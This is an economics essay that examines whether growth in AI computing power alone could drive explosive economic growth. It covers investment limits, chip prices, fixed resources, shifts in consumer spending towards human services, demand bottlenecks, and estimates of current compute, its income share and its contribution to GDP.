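The two-task economy used earlier shows this. Its output is 10√Q when Q is between 100 and 400, and (Q + 400)/4 above that. Suppose a unit of compute costs one unit of output, 10% of compute wears out each year and people invest 25% of output. When Q is 100, output is 100, so people add 25 units and lose 10, and compute grows by 15%. When Q is 400, output is only 200, and compute grows by 2.5%. Growth stops when Q reaches about 667. Output is then 267, and workers still receive 37.5% of income.

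Compute would grow without limit in this economy if people invested more than 40% of output, or if the price of compute fell by more than 37.5%. Otherwise the economy has general AI but never reaches the state in which output grows as fast as compute. Thompson and colleagues similarly warn that if the cost of doing tasks with AI falls only slowly, the economy could settle into an equilibrium in which compute stays bounded.

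Falling prices matter even more before full automation. Most output today does not come from AI, so an extra data centre adds little to the income available for building the next one. If output grows by 3% a year and people spend a constant share of it on compute, the amount of compute they buy also grows by 3% at constant prices, but by about 53% if each dollar buys 49% more compute every year. Past growth in compute therefore reflects falling prices and rising budgets, and provides very little evidence about whether compute could pay for its own expansion.

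### Why a rising share of spending cannot last

Compute can also grow because people spend more of their income on it. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in language models from 2014 to 2023 to greater investment in compute. More efficient hardware had the same effect as a 45-fold increase in compute, and better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase. The researchers note that without further gains in efficiency, cost would rise in proportion to computing power.

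Spending on compute can grow faster than income only for a limited time, because compute's share of output cannot exceed 100%. In 2024, the United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment, or 1.7% of GDP, according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite. If this spending grew 30% a year faster than GDP, it would reach 56% of GDP in about 13 years and all of GDP in less than 16. The rise from 1.7% to 56% would be a one-time, 33-fold increase in purchases relative to GDP. Once the share stopped rising, purchases could grow only as fast as output grew and prices fell.

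By then, AI might have automated enough work for output to grow quickly, in which case the rising share would have financed the transition to the economy described by Y = aQ. If it had not, growth in compute would slow sharply as soon as the share levelled off. Even in the fully automated economy, investing all output would raise growth to only 40% a year with Korinek and Suh's numbers.

Korinek and Suh also explain why compute's share of investment might rise quickly and then stop rising. When many tasks can suddenly be automated, compute is scarce, so it earns much more than other capital. All new investment goes into compute until its return has fallen to the return on everything else. From then on, compute is "just another form of capital", and investors expand every kind together. Reaching that point may take a long time.

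### Are chips still getting cheaper?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips will keep improving as they have in the past. They report two measures of progress in microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run most computers:

| Yearly improvement in performance | | Yearly improvement in performance per dollar | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 1994–2004 | 48% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 2004–2008 | 29% |
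| 2011–2015 | 12% | 2008–2013 | 8% |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | | |

The decline is steep on both measures, but the data end in 2018 for one and 2013 for the other, and they do not cover the specialised chips that run most AI. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that these chips have kept improving for longer, but expect them to reach the same limits eventually because manufacturers are already working close to the scale of atoms.

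Improvement in AI chips had not slowed in the same way by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips bought each quarter rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is about as fast as microprocessors improved in the 1990s. Newer AI chips cost more, but their performance has risen faster than their price.

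Three years of rapid progress show that the older microprocessor figures are a poor guide to how much computing power AI developers now get for their money, but not that the physical limits are far away. As the previous section discussed, research by AI could help extend the trend, although that would be technological progress and not just accumulation.

When chips get cheaper, p falls by a smaller percentage than chip prices do. Suppose chips make up $60 of every $100 spent on compute, and power supply, buildings and machinery make up the other $40. If chips deliver 49% more per dollar each year and nothing else gets cheaper, the cost of the same capacity falls to about $80 after one year and $48 after five, and it can never fall below $40. In the economy that starts with 18% growth, cheaper chips alone would then raise growth to at most 60%. The split is only illustrative, but the other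 costs would keep p above some minimum unless the technology behind them improved too.

### Adding a resource that nobody can produce

The argument so far has assumed that investment can expand every input to production. Korinek and Suh distinguish inputs that investment can expand, such as chips, robots, factories and power plants, from inputs in fixed supply, such as land, space, minerals and sunlight. If production needs a fixed input, each new unit of compute adds slightly less output than the last.

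Trammell and Korinek represent this with a version of

Y = Z × Q^0.95 × W^0.05

where W is the fixed factor, Z is the general level of technology, and the fixed factor receives 5% of income. They choose 5% because natural resources currently receive less than that, and their share is not noticeably rising. The exponents imply an elasticity of substitution of one between the fixed factor and compute.

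With Z constant, output per unit of compute now falls in proportion to Q^0.05. If compute starts out growing by 18% a year with 10% wear and a constant investment share, then after it has expanded n times,

growth of compute = 0.28 × n^(−0.05) − 0.10

Growth falls towards zero as n^0.05 approaches 2.8. That corresponds to an n of 2.8²⁰, or nearly a billion.

The table shows this case and two less favourable ones. In the first, the fixed factor's share is 10%, which Korinek and Suh use in their illustration. In the second, the share starts at 5%, but the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, so the fixed factor is harder to replace.

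| Expansion of compute | Growth with a 5% share, σ = 1 | Growth with a 10% share, σ = 1 | Growth with a 5% initial share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 times | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4% | Not reached |
| 1,000,000 times | 4% | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expansion at which growth ends | 880 million times | 30,000 times | 37 times |

In the first case, accumulation alone can sustain growth for a very long time, but not for ever. Compute expands tenfold in about 14 years and a thousandfold in about 52, when it is still growing by 10% a year. Output grows 95% as fast as compute throughout. Anyone planning for the next few decades could almost ignore a fixed factor of this kind.

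### How little other progress would be enough

A small amount of general technological progress, measured by Z, prevents growth from ending. If Z rises by 1%, output at first rises by 1%. With a constant investment share, the stock of compute eventually rises by 1% too. This raises output by another 0.95%, which pays for 0.95% more compute, and so on. In total, output rises by 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, times the original improvement. Progress of 1% a year in Z therefore sustains growth of 20% a year.

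In an economy where a third of income goes to capital, as it does today, the same 1% would sustain growth of only 1.5%. For comparison, productivity in US private business rose by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's measure.

Something other than computing power therefore has to improve if any fixed factor has an elasticity of one or less. But if the elasticity is one and the factor's share is small, the economy needs no more progress of other kinds than it has had in the past, and automated research might well supply that.

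The economy could take generations to reach the long-run rate of 20%, though. Suppose people invest 25% of output, a dollar of compute initially produces 50 cents of output a year, 10% of compute wears out each year and Z improves by 1% a year. Compute grows by 2.5% a year at first. Its growth rate rises as improvements in Z make each unit more productive, but takes about 70 years to reach 10% and 130 years to reach 15%. The investment share doesn't affect the long-run growth rate in this model, but it largely determines growth within the lifetimes of people alive today.

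### If resources are hard to replace

An elasticity of one is a generous assumption, because it implies that output could grow hundreds of millions of times larger with the same land and yearly supply of materials. Trammell and Korinek presume that growth with fixed resources and fixed technology cannot continue forever, and they also consider a harsher case in which the elasticity is below one.

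The effect is similar to that of a task that only people can do. If the fixed factor starts with 5% of income and σ is 0.5, even infinite compute could raise output to only 20 times its starting level. With the investment and wear assumed above, the economy would stop growing before that, when compute reached 37 times its starting level and output reached 13 times. The owners of the fixed factor would then receive about two-thirds of all income.

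Further growth would require technology that gets more out of each unit of the resource, such as chips that use less material or farming that needs less land. In the long run, output could grow only as fast as this technology improved. Trammell and Korinek add that growth could eventually slow even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of making new discoveries might increase faster than the economy could expand its research effort.

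We can't tell from the low income share of resources whether σ is one or below one. If σ were one, the share would stay constant whatever happened to technology. With σ below one, the share could have stayed low only if resource-saving technology improved about as fast as the economy grew. Trammell and Korinek find the second explanation plausible because studies often estimate an elasticity between energy and other inputs well below one over short periods, though it rises over longer ones.

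If an economy grows by 18% a year and σ is below one, resource-saving technology would also have to improve by 18% a year to keep the resource share constant, many times faster than it has in the past. Because the share starts so low, growth could still be rapid for some time before the shortage slowed it, but more compute alone would no longer be enough to sustain that growth.

### Energy, minerals and space

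The models do not show which resource would run short first. Thompson and colleagues name rare earth minerals, space and energy as possible limits. Restrepo already counts energy alongside compute in Q where physical work needs it, and he argues that AI would help expand the supply of other limiting factors, including land and energy.

Treating Q as a bundle makes sense for power plants, which an automated economy can build as it builds data centres. But assuming that Q grows is then a stronger assumption, because energy supply has to grow along with chip supply. If AI expands the supply of energy or land by finding better technology, that is also the kind of progress Restrepo says is not required.

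Minerals look like the weaker part of the objection. Trammell and Korinek point out that the rare earths used in electronics are present at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. With enough energy, people or machines could keep mining and refining them, at a higher cost. A mineral shortage would then mostly mean that more energy and equipment were needed, which would raise p.

Energy is plentiful by present standards. The sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, according to Trammell and Korinek. At 2% growth a year, in line with today's rates, energy use would take about 430 years to grow 5,000-fold. At 18%, in line with the rates these models produce, it would take about 50. Compute could expand for longer than that, because data centres currently use a small part of the world's energy and chips may become more efficient.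 Land would run short before sunlight did, because collecting all that sunlight would mean covering the planet.

Restrepo's long-run figure of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, for which he cites work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, leaves far more room. It is 10³³ times his estimate of current capacity, and capacity growing 18% a year would take about 460 years to reach it. Q still could not grow without bound, but Restrepo explains that his results only require Q to become sufficiently large.

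The figure does not support the case for accumulation without better technology. If energy for computing grew in step with total energy use, using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply fewer than four of the 33 factors of ten. Data centres could add a few more factors by taking a larger share of that energy. Most of the rest would have to come from far more efficient computing or from energy collected beyond the Earth. Either would require enormous technological progress, though Restrepo would count more efficient computing as part of the growth of Q.

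### Shortages in the next few years

Korinek and Suh expect chips and the equipment that makes them to be the likely bottlenecks in the short term.

Latham-Proença expects power supply, factories and logistics to delay the transition for longer. His rough guess is that AI research and software-heavy industries could change within a few years, while construction, regulation and company reorganisation take about another decade.

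None of these obstacles is a fixed factor. Investment can expand chip factories and power supplies, so shortages of them are not evidence of the permanent limits that Thompson and colleagues have in mind.

Delays can nevertheless reduce growth for as long as they last, even if every project is eventually completed. In the basic formula, money spent on compute produces working capacity at once. Suppose instead that it takes T years. The capacity that opens today was paid for out of the smaller output of T years ago, so growth g satisfies

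g = (i·a/p) × e^(−gT) − δ

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a two-year delay cuts growth from 18% to 12%, and a five-year delay cuts it to about 8%. Each year of delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster, because output has risen further by the time the new capacity opens.

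## Whether spending moves to things only people provide

An economy might be able to keep adding compute but run short of uses for it that people value. Restrepo's model rules this out because it applies constant returns to people's tastes as well as to production. As people in the model grow richer, they keep dividing their spending in the same proportions.

Economists call such preferences homothetic. Under them, spending can shift when one good becomes scarcer relative to another, with σ determining how far, but it doesn't shift just because people get richer. A household that spends 2% of its income on concerts would still spend 2% if its income rose a hundredfold and prices stayed the same.

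If tastes do change with income, a σ above one no longer guarantees that the share of spending on work left to people will shrink. Whether that work is accessory, and can stay fixed without becoming ever more valuable, depends partly on what much richer people would want to buy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) points out that few economic studies of AI examine what higher productivity will be for.

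### How the mix of spending affects measured growth

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. Philip Trammell explains why this matters for AI in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). Suppose output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and output of human services does not grow. GDP grows by 24% if automated goods take 80% of spending, but by only 6% if their share falls to 20%, even though their output is still growing by 30%.

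With constant returns, this weighted average equals the growth rate of F, so measured GDP is a good guide to output as Restrepo defines it. σ can still make the shares change quickly. The table starts with automated goods at 80% of spending and assumes that tastes do not change with income.

| Years | Automated share if σ = 0.5 | GDP growth | Automated share if σ = 2 | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
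| 0 | 80% | 24% | 80% | 24% |
| 5 | 52% | 16% | 89% | 27% |
| 10 | 22% | 7% | 94% | 28% |
| 15 | 7% | 2% | 97% | 29% |

If people also wanted relatively more human services as they grew richer, the automated share would fall faster in the first case and might fall in the second too.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) list five conditions for AI to bring double-digit growth, including "continued high spending on what gets automated". They think it extremely unlikely that all five will hold in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet money against growth of 15% in any year to 2033. They accept that growth theory allows double-digit growth and make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their argument does not contradict Restrepo's long-run result.

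The spending condition covers different problems. Spending could move to messy jobs that machines cannot yet do, or to goods that need scarce materials, and better technology might solve either problem. It could also move to "relational goods", whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, and better machines would not remove that demand.

### What people buy as they get richer

Thompson and colleagues see ample evidence that rising incomes change what people want, for example by moving demand towards healthcare, education and entertainment. They cite a 2021 paper that one of them, Danial Lashkari, wrote with Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Imas writes in the 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that this paper attributes over 75% of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

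Farming is the clearest example. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because productivity rose enormously while people could eat only so much. Artificial light is a more extreme case. Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. But nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light, and lighting is now such a small part of the economy that even a huge further improvement would barely affect GDP.

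This is good evidence against constant returns in consumption, but weaker evidence that spending will move towards human work, because services grew when only people could provide most of them. People may want more healthcare as they get richer without minding whether a machine provides it.

Household budgets give more direct evidence on that question. In US data for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. Imas reports that the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites research by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

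### Goods that people value for being human

Imas expects machine-made goods to become cheap and relational goods to take a growing share of spending. Besides art and craft, he counts teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as relational goods, and he says these kinds of work already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

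Part of the demand comes from wanting what others cannot have. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random subset of participants would be excluded from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. Doubling an economy's output of paintings cannot double the number of people who own something nobody else has. Thompson and colleagues mention such positional goods as another violation of constant returns.

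Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI can supply this kind of exclusivity. They had people bid on art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-generated one by only 21%. The result supports Imas's view that people see AI products as reproducible. But exclusivity still added value to the AI prints, and bids on prints are weak evidence of how a whole society would divide its income.

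How much could such a taste matter? In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild one could come to dominate spending. He writes a person's welfare as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of welfare and human-made goods at most 1. An extra unit of human work never adds more than 1, however rich people are.

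If L stays at 1 while K grows, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because people become satiated with machine-made goods, so each doubling of K eventually cuts the value of one more unit of them by far more than half. If K grew by 30% a year from 10, GDP would grow by only about 0.4%.

Restrepo's two categories cannot classify human work in this example, because welfare can never exceed 11. The value of everything else collapses, so human work comes to dominate spending even though its marginal value stays bounded.

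Human services can grow during a transition, because workers can move into them from automated jobs. If these services employed 30% of workers at the start and all workers 20 years later, their output would grow by about 6% a year. If automated goods made up 20% of spending and grew by 30% a year, GDP would then grow by 11% a year, compared with 6% if human services did not grow at all. The extra growth would end once all workers had moved.

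### Could enough compute outweigh the human touch?

Restrepo supports his assumption that it could with two examples. The first is an AI system that does everything the world's best therapists do, has complete information about its patient, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that people would insist on a human therapist. The second is a sick child who could get superior treatment from AI. He thinks parents wouldn't refuse that treatment for lacking the human touch.

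Trammell's formula suggests when this reasoning works. If K and L are both 1, people who lost all human-made goods would need only 19% more machine-made goods to be as well off as before. If K is 5 instead, no quantity would be enough, because people are already nearly satiated with machine-made goods. Losing human-made goods would lower their welfare by 0.63 units, and unlimited machine-made goods could raise it by only 0.07.

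Restrepo's examples assume that AI care is better as well as more plentiful, which makes them persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to recover. They are less persuasive for services where customers are partly paying for a person to do the work. For example, an AI system might give a more enjoyable concert than any human musician, but it could not satisfy someone who wants to hear a human perform.

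For art and sport, Restrepo instead relies on competition from AI-generated entertainment. He also finds it hard to see anything with cultural value as a bottleneck. He jokes in his slides that the American football star Tom Brady "would be a poor Colombian", meaning that Brady's high pay reflects one culture's way of allocating consumption and status. The example shows that no economy needs American football in particular, but not that an economy could do without all human performance, since a country that ignores one sport may spend heavily on another.

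Restrepo adds that even an art form everyone considered infinitely valuable would bring growing wages to only a few people. This is a strong argument against expecting such work to support most workers, but it does not settle whether the economy would keep growing. If half of all spending went to a hundred performers who could not produce more, that half would contribute nothing to GDP growth.

### New goods and other scarce things

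Trammell himself does not expect human-made goods to take over spending. In the Forethought essay, he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra income on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of that extra income, because people invented cars, smartphones and other goods that no number of horses could replace. In his formula, such inventions raise the ceiling of 10 on what machine-made goods can provide.

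He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although its maker has always been free to restrict supply. Competitors invented many rival drinks rather than flooding the market with one, and together the new drinks took most of the growth in demand. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%.

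Limited free time may also reduce demand for human services. An hour spent at a concert can't be spent on anything else, so people might turn down even free human performances if machine-made entertainment were much better. But machine-made entertainment faces the same limit, and once people have filled their free hours, it can grow only by improving.

Imas replies that Trammell is asking about labour's share of income in the very long run, whereas his own essay is about which sectors gain spending and jobs as AI makes commodities cheap. He thinks artisans lost out to factories because most households could afford only the cheaper product. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answers that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer, yet the share it spends on human performers is still close to zero.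 Comparing rich and poor households today also leaves out goods nobody has invented yet.

The historical record supports Trammell on performers, but less clearly on care and teaching, where people have had few machine-made alternatives. Even if a smaller share of spending went to human work, fast growth would not be guaranteed, because Trammell lists many other things that might absorb spending and they would affect GDP in different ways. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are in fixed supply, so money spent on them lowers measured growth just as money spent on human services does. Machines could make many more weapons, so an arms race might raise GDP quickly even if the two sides' weapons offset each other. Longer lives and research into new goods could keep people wanting more of what compute produces.

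New goods can also slow measured growth while making people better off. In Trammell's example, automation raises productivity by 30% a year for both an old good and a new one. People already have as much of the old good as they want at current prices, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. After 14 years, they consume 66 units of it for every unit of the old good. Productivity then starts doubling every year for the old good but stops rising for the new one. Because the old good is only one sixty-seventh of spending, GDP growth drops from 30% to 1.5%. Without the new good, growth would have risen to 100%, but people would have been worse off.

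The physicist Jess Riedel objected in a comment that the slowdown comes from the shape of people's preferences and would occur even if the second good had always been available. That seems right. Inventing new goods matters because it keeps changing which goods people are short of. Trammell thinks this could repeat indefinitely, so that output of every good eventually grows fast but GDP never does.

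### Who would buy the output

Another of Moll and Imas's conditions is that someone buys what automated firms produce and that firms invest to produce it. Imas showed how this could fail in a parable about an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income to buy anything, so the island produces only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although it could produce 10,000.

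In his model of the same problem, output depends on spending:

GDP = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, people spend 62 cents on average, and baseline spending (the part that doesn't depend on income) of 38 supports a GDP of 100. If automation cuts workers' share to 5%, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Even if lower prices raise baseline spending from 38 to 40, GDP falls to 52. Baseline spending would have to roughly double to prevent a fall.

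This version leaves out investment, which is how compute grows. Imas calculates that investment would have to exceed half of output to keep GDP at 100, and considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable opportunities appear. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, investment is 56% of output, because each dollar of capital earns 40 cents a year. So the disagreement is about whether capital would stay that profitable once its owners had most of what they wanted. Trammell suggests that some owners would keep accumulating capital for status, competing to own the most.

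Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments could give everyone a stake in capital through a public investment fund. But he expects weak demand to keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that mass automation would raise investment's share of output, and that a shrinking consumer market could then deprive AI innovation of returns. If investment rose from 25% to 56% of output, consumption would at first fall by 41%. At 18% growth, it would return to its original level in just over three years. With the two-year construction delay considered earlier, which cuts growth to 12%, that would take nearly five years.

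## How far the present economy is from compute-driven growth

In Restrepo's long run, compute is much larger than V, the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Compute also earns nearly all income, and output grows almost as fast as compute. We can roughly measure all three conditions, and by late 2026 the economy was a long way from meeting any of them.

### World compute and the human brain

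According to Epoch AI, the AI chips running worldwide at the end of March 2026 had the capacity of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists one H100 at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total was about 4 × 10²², or 40 times Restrepo's older figure of 10²¹. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because Epoch AI leaves out ordinary processors and counts 8-bit operations, which are fast but imprecise.

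Restrepo puts the computing power needed to replace one person in the long run at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second, or between 200 and 200,000 times the capacity of all today's AI chips. Those chips could replace 40 million people at the low end of Restrepo's range and 40,000 at the high end.

The time needed to close the gap depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If additions keep growing at that pace, the stock will soon grow about 2.5-fold a year too, because recent additions will make up most of it. The table also shows the much slower growth that Restrepo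 reports for 1980 to 2007.

| Yearly growth of compute | Years until compute matches all human brains, at 10¹⁵ each | Years at 10¹⁸ each |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (as in 2025) | 5 | 11 |
| 150% (as for additions since 2024) | 6 | 13 |
| 29% (as in 1980–2007) | 21 | 48 |

Compute would have to reach nine times V for output to grow 90% as fast as compute, rather than half as fast. That would take two more years if compute tripled every year, or almost nine more if it grew 29% a year.

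But brain estimates are a poor guide to V. They count the operations a brain performs, while α, the compute a task requires, depends on the task and the algorithm. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any accountant while using a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵ operations per second. For work that nobody knows how to automate, α is infinite, so V is strictly infinite today. The brain figures are a guess about how much compute algorithms will eventually need.

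Whether AI would be cheaper than human workers depends heavily on the guess. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates US spending on AI compute and the capacity it paid for, which together imply a price of about $20,000 a year for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, 10¹⁵ operations per second cost about $10,000 a year and 10¹⁸ cost about $10 million. If the low figure is right, AI would cost less than most workers in rich countries as soon as the algorithms existed, but if the high figure is right, it would be too expensive for almost any job.

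The comparison also treats everyone as working all the time. Fewer than half of the eight billion people have jobs, and a full-time worker puts in about 40 of the week's 168 hours, while chips can run day and night. Allowing for both cuts the compute needed by about nine-tenths, which is equivalent to two years of growth if compute triples each year. On the other hand, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips can fall short of their specifications in practice.

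Operations per second also don't fully measure how much work a chip can do, because memory and the connections between chips matter too. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How much of income goes to compute

If firms pay for each unit of compute what one more unit would add to output, compute's total income is that amount multiplied by the number of units. Dividing this income by total output gives the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. Compute's share of income therefore approximately measures how much the economy gains from slightly more compute.

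Information technology as a whole has made up a small and fairly stable share of US value added, roughly 3% to 4.5% since 1985, according to a chart in Jones's slides. Computing capacity grew fast over this period, but prices fell about as fast as quantities rose.

Korinek and McKelvey put US spending on AI compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.7% of GDP. At the 2025 share, a 1% increase in AI compute adds about 0.007% to output.

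By the same reasoning, the tripling of US capacity in 2025 should have added about half a percentage point to output, given an average share of 0.5% over the year. The immediate gain was probably smaller. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of compute goes to research and training, which raise output later if at all, and companies may be paying for benefits they expect but don't yet get.

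The trend in AI compute's share of GDP favours Restrepo's view more than its current level does. The share rose about fivefold in two years while computing got cheaper, which did not happen to information technology as a whole. It would rise if AI were taking over new kinds of work, but also if investors were too optimistic.

Growth in spending on compute has to slow. Spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025, and at that rate it would exceed the whole of US GDP by about 2031. Compute could keep tripling long enough to match the low estimate of human brains' computing power, but probably not the high one, unless economic output starts growing much faster or the price of computing falls much faster than it has.

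### Why 2,000% growth in AI hardly shows in GDP

Compute capacity in the United States is growing about a hundred times as fast as output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the gap is even wider after adjusting for the quality of what AI produces.

| Growth in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | 145% | 142% |
| Raw computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | 2,290% | 2,271% |

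Korinek and McKelvey use data centres' electricity consumption, the mix of chips installed and the power each type draws to estimate how many hours the chips ran. They multiply these hours by the chips' speed to get computing capacity, and by rental prices to get spending. Data on chip sales, which are largely independent of the electricity figures, broadly agree with these estimates once adjusted for their worldwide coverage.

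The quality adjustment uses the prices that AI companies charge. For models that reach a given score on standard tests, the lowest price per word of output fell by about 97% a year. But responses became 2.2 times as long each year, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given piece of AI work fell by 94%, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much. Spending grew 2.4-fold, so the output of AI in use grew about 39-fold. They estimate a smaller gain for training, where the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds a year, and they average the two gains.

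In Restrepo's terms, the 214% is growth in Q, while the 2,271% also reflects a falling α. But the second figure rests on the assumption that models with the same test score are worth the same to the economy, and Korinek and McKelvey stress that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that if all the quality improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and do not claim that errors in measuring AI are yet large enough to matter much for GDP.

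They attribute the contrast mainly to falling prices. AI produces far more each year, but each piece of work sells for far less, as happened with semiconductors. They expect this to change if AI starts to compete mainly with human workers instead of with last year's AI. The price of AI work could then fall more slowly, and growth in capacity would show up in GDP.

The price of AI's work is another way to tell how close the economy is to Restrepo's long run. In a fully automated economy, AI's work could not keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, because everything else would be AI's work too. A price that falls by 94% a year means that the rest of the economy cannot yet use the added supply at the old price. If the price fell more slowly while capacity kept growing fast, that would be a sign that AI was becoming more widely useful, although slower progress in algorithms or a shortage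 of chips could also slow the fall.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find little effect of AI on productivity so far. They accept that productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects on investment and prices are clearer, since demand from data centres has made memory chips and other inputs more expensive. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

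These findings are compatible with Korinek and McKelvey's, because what AI systems could produce can grow much faster than what the economy gains from them. They are also compatible with Restrepo's model, in which even very fast growth in compute adds little to output while compute receives less than 1% of income.

### What the data-centre boom contributes

Building compute also raises GDP directly, whether or not anyone does useful work with it. The economist Jason Furman estimates this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's forecasting model of the US economy. Spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

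In the simulation, this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that the United States imports three-quarters of it, and imported equipment adds to production abroad rather than at home. Higher interest rates also hold back other investment, such as housing. The boom also raised share prices, which encourages people to spend, and including this effect brings the total to 0.6%. If both the building and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, which Furman says would look nothing like a recession.

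The simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using the data centres, so Furman's estimate shows only how building compute has affected demand. He believes a small productivity gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs debatable. Restrepo's argument concerns what compute produces once it is running, so a boom or slump in construction would neither support nor refute it.

### How much work AI can do, and how much it does

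Evidence of what AI *can* do goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues cited a low score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, as a sign of AI's limits. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% that May. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to economic work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

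A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence that α has become finite for a good deal of work done on a computer. The index does not cover physical work or jobs that depend on knowing a particular company, and it does not show whether AI is cheaper than the freelancer.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to 14% of the work people do in the US economy, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. They assume it raises productivity by about 35% to 57% where people use it. Since labour receives about 60% of income, the total gain would be around 0.3% of output. A gain that small would be very hard to detect in national statistics, and it fits what the Federal Reserve economists found.

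### Forecasts for the next decade

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Charles Jones, who stresses weak links in his own work, is a coauthor. They describe three scenarios for 2030 but do not assign probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that people do with AI or hand over to it | 4% | 12% | 30% |
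| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

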